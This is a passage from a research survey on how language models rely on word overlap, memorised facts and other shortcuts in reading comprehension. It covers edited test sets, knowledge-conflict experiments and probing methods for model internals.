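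Words shared with the question hurt performance when they appeared in an irrelevant sentence. The team added a distractor such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper", well away from the needle. This reduced the longest context at which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its base score from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. The result resembles what happened to the SQuAD models in 2017, except that this distractor did not offer a plausible answer.

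Reasoning before answering helped, but accuracy still fell on longer texts. On the ten hardest combinations of needle and question, the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues think attention is less effective at finding the relevant sentence when no words match, but they did not examine the models' internals to confirm this.

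Overlap may also influence LLMs on short texts. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven LLMs on NLI pairs containing metaphors and concluded that lexical overlap and sentence length affected accuracy more than the metaphors did. In many such datasets, the hypothesis copies the premise with one or two words changed. On one of these datasets, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 95.0% to 87.6% when Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri replaced the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases, which should be easier to understand. On a dataset with more natural sentences, it fell only from 90.5% to 88.6%. Overlap could explain this difference, but the pattern was not consistent across datasets. The paraphrases were written by an LLM, and some may have changed the meaning enough to make the original label wrong.

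### The effect of length alone

NoLiMa scores fall as the text gets longer, so length itself could be part of the problem. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems. They separately asked the models to recite the information word for word, to check that the models could still find it.

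When researchers extended 1,000 MMLU problems to 30,000 tokens by inserting text, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of them perfectly, as many as when they were short, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the inserted text was only spaces, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the inserted tokens, so that the only difference from the short problem was the distance between the information and the question.

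The effect was much smaller in most tests on larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics problems, 1.0 on MMLU and nothing on a task of adding three numbers from a list. Gemini gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems. As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant information and then answer from this shorter text, which improved GPT-4o's results on RULER by up to 4%.

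Length could therefore account for some of the decline on NoLiMa, particularly in smaller models. A model might find the sentence about the opera house but fail to connect it with Dresden because of the text in between. Llama's near-perfect score on the direct questions does not rule this out, because those questions require no such connection. The runs with the newspaper sentence kept the question, the needle and the length of the text the same, and added only one irrelevant sentence that repeated a word from the question, so length cannot explain why GPT-4o did worse in them.

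## Does the answer change when the meaning changes?

The distractor sentences in the previous section didn't change the correct answer, so a good model would give the same answer with or without them. Other tests change the meaning of the question or passage so that the old answer becomes wrong. For example, if a test edits the passage so that the tunnel was due to open in 1961 but opened in 1964, a model that still gives 1961 as the opening year is wrong.

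If a model repeats its old answer after an edit has changed the correct one, that is better evidence of a shortcut than a confident answer to scrambled text. People can still answer the question from the edited text, so it is clear what the model should have done. Changing only a few words also preserves most of the lexical overlap and any artefacts in the example, so a model that relies on these will tend to repeat its old answer. However, someone has to work out the new answer. Ho and colleagues list 11 methods that edit examples without changing the answer and only four that change it.

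Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each document repeats an old value several times and later replaces it with a new one. The correct answer is the latest value, but in every training document this was also the rarest. In this extreme case, only an edit could distinguish the rule of choosing the latest value from the rule of choosing the rarest. All 75 models in the main analysis reached at least 99.9% accuracy. Liao and Liang then turned all but one of the old values into copies of the new one, so that the two rules disagreed. In one setting, this edit pushed the model towards the rarest value in 98% of documents after one training run, but in just 10% after another that differed only in its random seed.

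### Swapping a name in the question

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) studied models that keep their answer when a change of meaning has made it wrong. They call this undersensitivity. In one SQuAD 2.0 passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, BERT-large correctly answered "San Mateo" with probability 0.98. When asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to, it gave the same answer with probability 0.99.

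A search program looked for such questions by replacing names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. An altered question x′ counted as a success only if it made the original answer ŷ more probable than the original question x did:

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

With up to six replacements per question, name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions that BERT had answered. Swaps of other words, such as "betrayed" for "patronized", succeeded on as many as 95%. But some of the new questions had the same correct answer as before, and others were nonsense, such as "Who built the monks?" Welbl and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 84% of the successful name swaps and 51% of the successful word swaps were valid. Name swaps therefore exposed a real error on roughly 46% of the questions (0.547 × 0.84).

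For nearly half of the questions, the program found a wrong name that left BERT's answer unchanged. This is a worst case, because the program could try up to 7,680 versions of each question and needed only one to succeed. When the researchers instead searched a large collection of existing questions, they rarely found one that left the answer unchanged. BERT evidently does use names to some extent. RoBERTa did better, with name swaps succeeding on 34.5% of questions.

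Welbl and colleagues tried two defences. Both added altered questions to the training data, labelled "no answer". One used random name swaps, and the other used swaps that had fooled the model.

| Training | Successful name swaps | Answerable questions (F1) | Unanswerable questions (F1) | All questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random swaps added | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
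| Successful swaps added | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random swaps gave the most protection, and much of it carried over to names not in the training data. They also lowered scores on answerable questions by five points, so some of the improvement may come from the model abstaining more often. Adding successful swaps protected the model less but barely lowered those scores.

### Contrast sets

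Swapping names automatically does not guarantee that the answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts, usually the dataset's creators, edit test examples by hand. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one passage, the agent Matt Helm must stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets", so the gadgets are Helm's. The edit changes the phrase to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", so the gadgets are Tung-Tze's.

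The experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets without checking which edits fooled a model. Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. The table shows four reading-comprehension datasets. DROP tests counting, sorting and arithmetic, Quoref tests whether a model can tell what names and pronouns refer to, and ROPES tests whether it can apply a general statement to a new situation. Scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref, exact match for ROPES and accuracy for BoolQ.

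| Dataset | Model, original | Model, altered | Model, consistency | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% | – | – |
| Quoref | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6% | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% | – | – |

Consistency is lower than accuracy because one wrong answer makes the whole set count as wrong. Suppose a set contains a yes/no question and one edited version with the opposite answer. A model that ignores the edit gives the same answer to both, so it always gets one right and one wrong. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Consistency is therefore a useful way to detect models that ignore edits.

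It also falls when a model makes scattered errors for other reasons. A model that gets each example right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will have a consistency of 64% on sets of two but only 33% on sets of five (0.8⁵). Sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. In BoolQ, each original had an average of 4.8 altered versions, so independent errors would have given a consistency of roughly

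0.861 × 0.711⁴·⁸ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. RoBERTa's actual 59.0% means that its errors were concentrated in some of the sets.

The altered DROP questions were sometimes harder than the originals, because the experts added reasoning steps. But this can't explain the whole fall in score, since the model scored 67.5 F1 on questions with added steps and only 47.3 on questions where the experts had changed the order of events. Many of the original questions ask which of two events came first, and they typically follow the order of the paragraph, so a model could learn to answer them without comparing dates.

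### Goals that were almost scored

Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, used a program to write short football reports in which a word or two can mean that an event did not happen. Each example has three versions. In one example, the question is who scored the farthest goal, and a later sentence says that Amanda Collins scored from 23 metres.

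| Version | Earlier sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Naomi Daniel curled in a goal from 26 metres. | Naomi Daniel |
| Edited | Naomi Daniel almost curled in a goal from 26 metres. | Amanda Collins |
| Control | (deleted) | Amanda Collins |

The original and the control show whether the model can handle football reports at all, since it had trained on other kinds of text. The measure, called DICE, counts only the examples where it can:

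DICE = (examples with all three versions right) / (examples with the original and control right)

Schlegel and colleagues tested 12 kinds of model, most of them encoders, after fine-tuning each on four datasets in turn. The average DICE score was 19%, compared with 5% for random guessing. BERT-base scored 13% and BERT-large 15%. The highest score was 40%, for a large version of ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer. People got 87% of the edited examples right.

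When the model got only the edited version of an example wrong and the other two versions right, it repeated the original answer 82% of the time, so it had apparently ignored the edit rather than been confused by it. Words like "almost" appear in the usual training data but rarely affect the answer. Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions whose passages had such a word near the answer and found only one where it changed the answer. A BERT-base model trained directly on the football examples scored 98%, so BERT's design doesn't prevent it from handling such words, although the model also learned some of the templates' regularities.

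### Memory against passage

If an edit only adds a word such as "almost", the old answer is still in the passage, and a model that gives it may have found it there. To test whether a model is answering from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), researchers have to remove the old answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues did this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by replacing every mention of the answer with another name, date or number. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout the passage. A model that still answers "Germany" must have got it from training.

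They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If p_o is the share of altered passages for which it gives the original answer and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

For example, if a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, then M_R = 20/70, or about 29%. The formula leaves out the 30 other answers, so a low ratio does not mean the model read the passage correctly.

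The main tests used T5, a generative model, fine-tuned on Natural Questions with passages from a search system. The ratio was 29.5% on its training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio therefore mostly reflected memory of the fine-tuning data, not general knowledge from pre-training. The model also relied more on memory when the search system had often returned training passages that lacked the answer.

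Larger models relied more on memorized answers. On questions from training, the ratio rose from less than 15% for T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion. But in the football tests, larger models were better at detecting the edits. These results are compatible because a larger model can be better at both reading a text and recalling memorized answers.

Extractive models such as RoBERTa cannot show this kind of memory, because they can only copy from the passage and the original answer is no longer there. RoBERTa's ratio was therefore near zero, but it still gave neither the original answer nor the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% on NewsQA. Some of these errors may be due to poor substitutions, since human annotators picked the intended answer for 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

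In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. The training data included altered passages, where the two answers should differ, and empty or unrelated passages, where the passage answer should be "unanswerable". On altered passages, the passage answer was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a model with ordinary training. On normal passages, the new training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

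The model did not fully separate its answer from memory and its answer from the passage. The answer from memory should not depend on the passage, but it was correct 31% of the time with an empty passage and 45% with an altered one, probably because the rest of the altered passage still contained hints. Memory also affected the answer that should have come from the passage. When the researchers replaced Johnny Depp with Ben Savage in a passage about *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model gave Johnny Depp as both answers.

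### Large language models and invented facts

To see how much LLMs depend on familiar facts, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones. They preserved the logic of each text, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. Each text had 12 questions, some requiring arithmetic or comparisons of dates. The table shows accuracy for six of the nine LLMs tested.

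| Model | Real | Fictitious | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 2.8 |

The scores on fictitious texts are some of the best evidence that LLMs answer from context. No model could have remembered facts about invented people and companies, and a model cannot subtract one date from another just by matching words. But some answers were the same in both versions, and others required the model to say that the text lacked the information. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, all nine models scored significantly lower with fictitious facts, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

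The models rarely failed by recalling the real answer, which matched only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers to fictitious reasoning questions. Familiar names seem to help in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues did not identify. Invented names may also be harder to track. In a further test, the researchers replaced only some of the facts. Accuracy was lowest when about half were fictitious and partly recovered when all were, so real names next to false facts seem to cause additional errors.

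The gap between accuracy with real facts and with fictitious ones was similar in the two GPT-OSS models, despite their different sizes. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy but did not close the gap. On reasoning questions, OLMo Think scored 15.0 points higher than OLMo Instruct with real facts and 12.6 points higher with fictitious ones. More reasoning effort did not significantly change GPT-OSS 20B's gap. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that, on simple factual questions, reasoning helps models mostly by letting them recall facts they have learned. This may explain why the gap remains, since recall would help more with famous companies than with invented ones.

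### Which answer is the mistake?

So far, an answer from memory has counted as an error whenever the passage contradicted it. This is right for a program whose job is to report what a document states. A lawyer who asks for the date in a contract wants the date as written, even if it is a misprint. But someone who asks a general assistant when the Channel Tunnel opened, and happens to paste in a web page with the wrong year, probably wants the correct year.

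This makes some of the T5 results look better. Longpre and colleagues also made absurd substitutions, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training data. T5 did not follow the passage in those cases, but keeping the original answer was also sensible.

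An instruction can determine whether a model should answer from a document or from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five LLMs on questions about films, books and people, each with a one-sentence document that contradicted the correct answer. In one condition, the models received no instruction about which source to trust. In another, they answered from memory before seeing the document. For 100 of the 450 questions, they also received instructions to use only the document or only their own knowledge. The table shows how often they gave the document's answer.

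| Model | No instruction | After answering from memory | "Only the document" | "Own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The last two columns use the same questions and documents, so the instruction alone caused the difference. The first three models could evidently use either source when told to. Llama and DeepSeek often gave the document's answer when told not to, which is an error. It is unclear whether the 98% in the first column is good or bad, because nobody had told the models which source to trust.

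The perfect scores for following the document are less impressive than they look. A typical document was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", and the question was who directed *Supercock*, so the word matcher would also have scored 100%. The models could correctly answer only 40–62% of the questions from memory, so in many cases the document did not compete with a correct answer. When Claude had first answered from memory, it switched to the document's answer on 95% of the most obscure topics and 72% of the best known.

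How a passage presents the false fact may matter too. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Xie and colleagues found LLMs' behaviour depends strongly on whether the contradicting evidence is coherent. Longpre and colleagues swapped one name, which left the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer. Jeripity Venkata thinks differences in coherence explain why models kept to their memorised answers in some studies and readily adopted the passage's answer in others, but he did not vary coherence in his own experiment.

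Resistance to the passage is most worrying when the model's knowledge is out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, describes experiments on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Passages were less likely to change models' answers about such facts, even though a document reader needs the passage most for these questions. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than how well known it was.

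*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines LLMs that grade other models' answers against a supplied reference answer, and reports failures when the reference conflicts with what the grading model has learned. The instruction to use the reference is clear, so a model that grades from its own knowledge instead has made a mistake even if the reference is false.

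## What do probes show inside the model?

Two models can answer every altered question identically and still work differently inside. Researchers therefore also study the vectors a model computes between its input and its answer, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on them.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's vectors record parts of speech. She runs BERT on sentences whose words have known parts of speech and saves the vector h_i of each word i from one layer. She then trains a classifier on these vectors while leaving BERT itself unchanged. If the probe is linear, its probabilities for the possible labels are

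p_i = softmax(A h_i + b)

where A has one row of weights for each label and b has one number for each label. The probe sees one vector at a time, so if it correctly labels "open" as a verb in one sentence and an adjective in another, the vector must contain information about the surrounding words.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. BERT's output layer can leave some of the information in a token's vector unused, and a probe may be detecting that part.

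Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can find information a model did not need for its task. They trained NLI models only on examples whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help to choose the label. A probe on the simplest model still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when that model had trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Most of the tense information came from word vectors pre-trained on other text, since accuracy was only about 60% when the vectors started out random. These models predate BERT, but BERT has far more pre-training, so it could easily retain information that its question-answering version never uses.

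### BERT layer by layer

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, probed every layer of BERT models fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1, HotpotQA and bAbI. Their five tasks were to name an entity's type, decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), classify the relation between two entities, classify the question, and recognise supporting facts, the sentences needed for the answer. On SQuAD, the supporting fact was simply the sentence that contained the answer.

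They also plotted the vectors of all the tokens in individual examples, reduced to two dimensions. One SQuAD question was "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", and the answer was "detention". The plots suggested four phases:

1. In the early layers, words cluster by topic, with school words in one group and countries in another.
2. In the middle layers, they cluster by their relations in the passage. "Detention" joins "schools" and the countries that use it.
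3. Later, the question's words move close to the words of the supporting fact.
4. In the last layers, "detention" separates from the other words.

The probe results broadly matched this order. The probes detected entity types in earlier layers than coreference or relations, and detected supporting facts best in the higher layers. Fine-tuning had little effect on the entity, coreference and relation scores, but it made question types easier to detect in the SQuAD model from the fifth layer on, and harder in the bAbI model. We would expect this if the SQuAD model used question types and the bAbI model, trained on rigid templates, did not need them.

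When BERT wrongly answered "lectures" to another SQuAD question, the plots showed the question's words next to the wrong sentence. When BERT was unsure, most tokens often stayed in a single cluster.

In the third phase, BERT seems to find the relevant sentence as a reader would, but word matching could produce the same pattern. SQuAD questions share many words with their supporting facts, and identical words start out with identical token vectors. Van Aken and colleagues note that matching words and recognising entities are enough to solve the detention question. Their bAbI example is more demanding, because working out what Emily fears requires combining "Emily is a wolf" with "Wolves are afraid of cats". In that example, the question's words moved next to the second sentence, which also contains "afraid of". The plots therefore show which sentence BERT linked to the question, but not whether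 it did so by reasoning or by matching words.

### When the probe takes a shortcut

Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021), in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, asked whether learning to answer questions improves a model's grasp of grammar. Like van Aken and colleagues, they used edge probing, in which the probe receives only the vectors of a phrase or a pair of phrases from the sentence. The table compares BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. The first column shows F1 on SQuAD. Semantic roles describe who did what to whom.

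| What the probe tested | SQuAD | Semantic roles | Coreference | Part of speech | Entity type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | – | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| After SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| After SQuAD with random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| Memorising rule, no BERT | – | 44.5 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 73.3 |

The coreference probe hardly distinguished a good question-answering model from one that had learned to return random noun phrases. It was no better at telling good models from bad ones on Quoref, whose questions usually require coreference. After the researchers removed Quoref questions that could be solved by simple rules or without pronouns, a fully fine-tuned model scored 38.4 F1 and a model with only its output layer trained scored 6.8. Their scores on the coreference probe were 83.1 and 81.7, respectively.

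The last row of the table shows why. The memorising rule looks up each test example in the probe's training data and returns the label it had there. If the example isn't there, the rule picks a label at random, in proportion to how common each label is. It nearly matched BERT on coreference, as would a rule that always answered "no", since 78.3% of the pairs did not refer to the same thing. A probe can therefore score well by exploiting its dataset, just as a question-answering model can.

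Ray Choudhury and colleagues scored pairs that referred to the same thing separately from pairs that did not. Their best fine-tuned model scored 13.3 points higher than the original BERT on the first kind and 1.2 points lower on the second. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved coreference and that the uneven data had hidden the improvement. Some of the gain may have come only from the probe classifying more pairs as referring to the same thing, although overall accuracy also rose by 1.9 points.

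### Control tasks

A control task measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. If "tunnel" gets label 17, it has that label in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

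selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, a predecessor of BERT.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but could memorise far more. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Van Aken and colleagues used two-layer probes, so some of their scores may also reflect what the probes themselves learned.

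Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that these control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. Control tasks can show that a probe is able to memorise, but they cannot rule out every other way it could succeed.

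Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign labels at random, which works even when there are only two labels. Ray Choudhury and colleagues thought that no control task was possible for coreference because it would only swap the two labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls for a two-label task in LLMs. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

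According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, high selectivity indicates that the vectors encode the property. The model may still not use it. Ravichander and colleagues' probe detected tense in a model that did not need it, and the probe could not have memorised the test words because they were kept out of its training data.

### Did the right words matter?

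Another approach is to decide which words a question requires, then check whether the model relied on them. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury et al., 2022) takes this approach. For example, to answer "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?", a reader has to interpret "earlier", find the two release years (2003 and 1932) and choose the smaller.

They tested this last step by replacing "earlier" with "later", which reverses the answer. They also tried replacing it with a comparative that the model had not seen in training. In 100 examples with questions that require coreference, they changed the answer by adding a sentence to the passage. Scores are F1.

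| Model | Comparison | Reversed | Reversed, new word | Coreference | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

All but the smallest model did well on familiar comparatives, so they must have used words such as "earlier". Their scores dropped sharply on new comparatives. BERT-base did little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time because there are only two films to choose from. The models seem to have learned to respond to particular words rather than to compare. On coreference, even RoBERTa-large lost 21 points.

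The researchers also estimated each word's importance with saliency scores from two methods. Occlusion masks a word and measures the change in the answer's probability. Integrated gradients is the method Mudrakarta and colleagues used on shortened questions. The researchers then checked how often a model answered correctly before and after the edit while also giving the comparative a higher saliency score than words that should not matter.

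The two methods gave opposite results for the effect of model size. Agreement on comparison questions rose from 16.3% for BERT-small to 67.0% for RoBERTa-large when measured by occlusion, but fell from 86.3% to 33.8% when measured by integrated gradients. The occlusion result fits the edits better, and the researchers suspect that integrated gradients may not reflect how the models decide. But they also consider it possible that small models do give these words a lot of weight and perform worse as a result.

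Saliency can at best show that a word affected the model's answer, not that the model understood it. For example, a model that always chose the second film after "earlier" and the first after "later" would depend heavily on the right word without comparing any dates. The edited questions are better evidence of understanding.

### Shared words in the layers of LLMs

HANS and NoLiMa show that word overlap can affect a model's answers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for its effect in the vectors of each layer. They used triplets of sentences:

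- The anchor is a sentence such as "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- The paraphrase has the same meaning: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- The distractor reuses the anchor's words with a different meaning: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

At each layer, they turned a sentence into one vector, either by averaging the vectors of its tokens or by taking the last token's vector. They scaled all vectors to length 1 and measured the distance between them. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor a and paraphrase p are closer to each other than either is to the distractor d. The success rate at layer ℓ is the share of the triplets in the dataset D for which this holds:

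SR_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ 1[d_ℓ(a, p) < min{d_ℓ(a, d), d_ℓ(p, d)}]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. For example, if the anchor is 0.5 from the paraphrase and 0.3 from the distractor, the triplet fails. With random distances, a third of the triplets would succeed.

Some triplets came from a set of 4,752 image captions like the one about the spoon. The other 125,000 came from factual statements in which the distractor usually names a different person or place. The models included ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, which are LLMs trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

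Word overlap caused errors throughout the models. With averaged vectors, the success rate often fell in the middle layers and recovered in later ones, though many captions still failed near the final layer. Instruction tuning made little difference in the first half of the network and helped more in the second. The embedding models were nearly perfect on the factual statements, where a changed name is easy to spot. On the captions, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and did poorly when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what.

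To find out whether the layers simply stored the words themselves, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover each token from its vector. For a token's vector h at a given layer, the probe computes

z = W h + b

and compares z with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary by cosine similarity. The highest similarity identifies the predicted token. This worked very well in the early layers, worst in the middle ones and somewhat better again later, before another decline near the end. The vectors' performance on a collection of tasks that depend on meaning, such as finding relevant documents, often dipped in the middle layers too.

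In this valley, at about 40–60% of the model's depth, the words were hardest to recover from the vectors, but the vectors did not represent meaning any better. Errors from word overlap were also most common there, which is surprising given how hard the words were to recover. However, sentences with the same words can still have similar vectors even when a linear probe cannot recover those words. The team considered whether the valley occurs because the model compresses information in its middle layers, but one embedding model had a similar valley without much compression.

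These results matter directly for systems that choose documents or grade text by comparing vectors. BERTScore, which compares a summary with a reference using contextual vectors, rated a distractor with overlapping words at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases. The results are weaker evidence about how LLMs answer questions, because a model answering a question can attend to each token separately and does not have to compress the passage into one vector. Rizwan and colleagues therefore say that their probes do not establish a causal mechanism.

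### Removing information

To test whether a model uses information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT's last layer. They trained a linear probe with weights W to predict a property, then applied a projection P that deletes every direction the probe relied on, so that

W P h = 0

for every vector h. They trained a new probe on what remained, deleted its directions too and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT could still predict the words of the text, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

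| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Entity type | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the start of a phrase almost as accurately as a word's part of speech, but removing the phrase-start information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on a property.

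Removing part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy far more than removing random directions did. But the projection could also have removed other information correlated with part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct part-of-speech labels back to the output layer and retrained it, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the missing labels were enough to explain the drop. The comparison with random removal is less useful for grammatical relations, where the method deleted 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but random removal also lowered it, to 12.3%.

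The phrase result applies only to the last layer, since BERT could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The projection also removes only information that a linear probe can find. Predicting words is a different task from answering questions, so BERT might need phrase boundaries for one but not the other.

### Tracing an answer from the passage

Researchers can also run a model on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run to the other, a method called patching. If the answer changes, the copied part affected it. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) applies patching to three LLMs with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, a passage falsely places Seattle's Space Needle in New York, and the model answers "New York". The researchers then copied in the outputs of selected attention heads (the attention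 operations within a layer) from a run about a different place.

Replacing about ten heads reduced the average probability of the passage's answer to less than 5%. When the models answered from memory, the researchers had to replace more than 30 heads, mostly different ones, to get a relatively large effect. The models therefore seem to use partly separate mechanisms to answer from the passage and from memory. However, the passages in the memory test had a punctuation mark or something similarly irrelevant in place of the answer, so they offered no plausible competing answer.

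Basu and colleagues also found an attention head in each model that reliably attends to the answer in the passage. It often did so even when the model answered from memory, so attention to the right words does not show that the model used them. Telling the model which text this head picked out improved its accuracy by up to 9%.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, traced how Qwen3-8B copies a name from its prompt. They used 100 famous names in five simple prompts, such as a statement that Einstein is my friend followed by a request for my friend's name. When attention to the name was limited to a few neighbouring layers, the model never succeeded if those layers were among the first 18 of its 36. Most of the copying happened in two groups of layers in the second half, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Blocking attention to the name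 in those groups also caused the most failures.

The surrounding words mattered too. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name, the model could still read the name directly, but almost half the time it gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the prompts, it often failed altogether. For example, when asked which of apple, mouse, Nobel and flute was a person, it answered "Mouse". Its late layers now attended much less to the name, and restoring that attention corrected nearly all of these failures. The surrounding words did not usually store the name, because the model almost always failed when it could read only those words.

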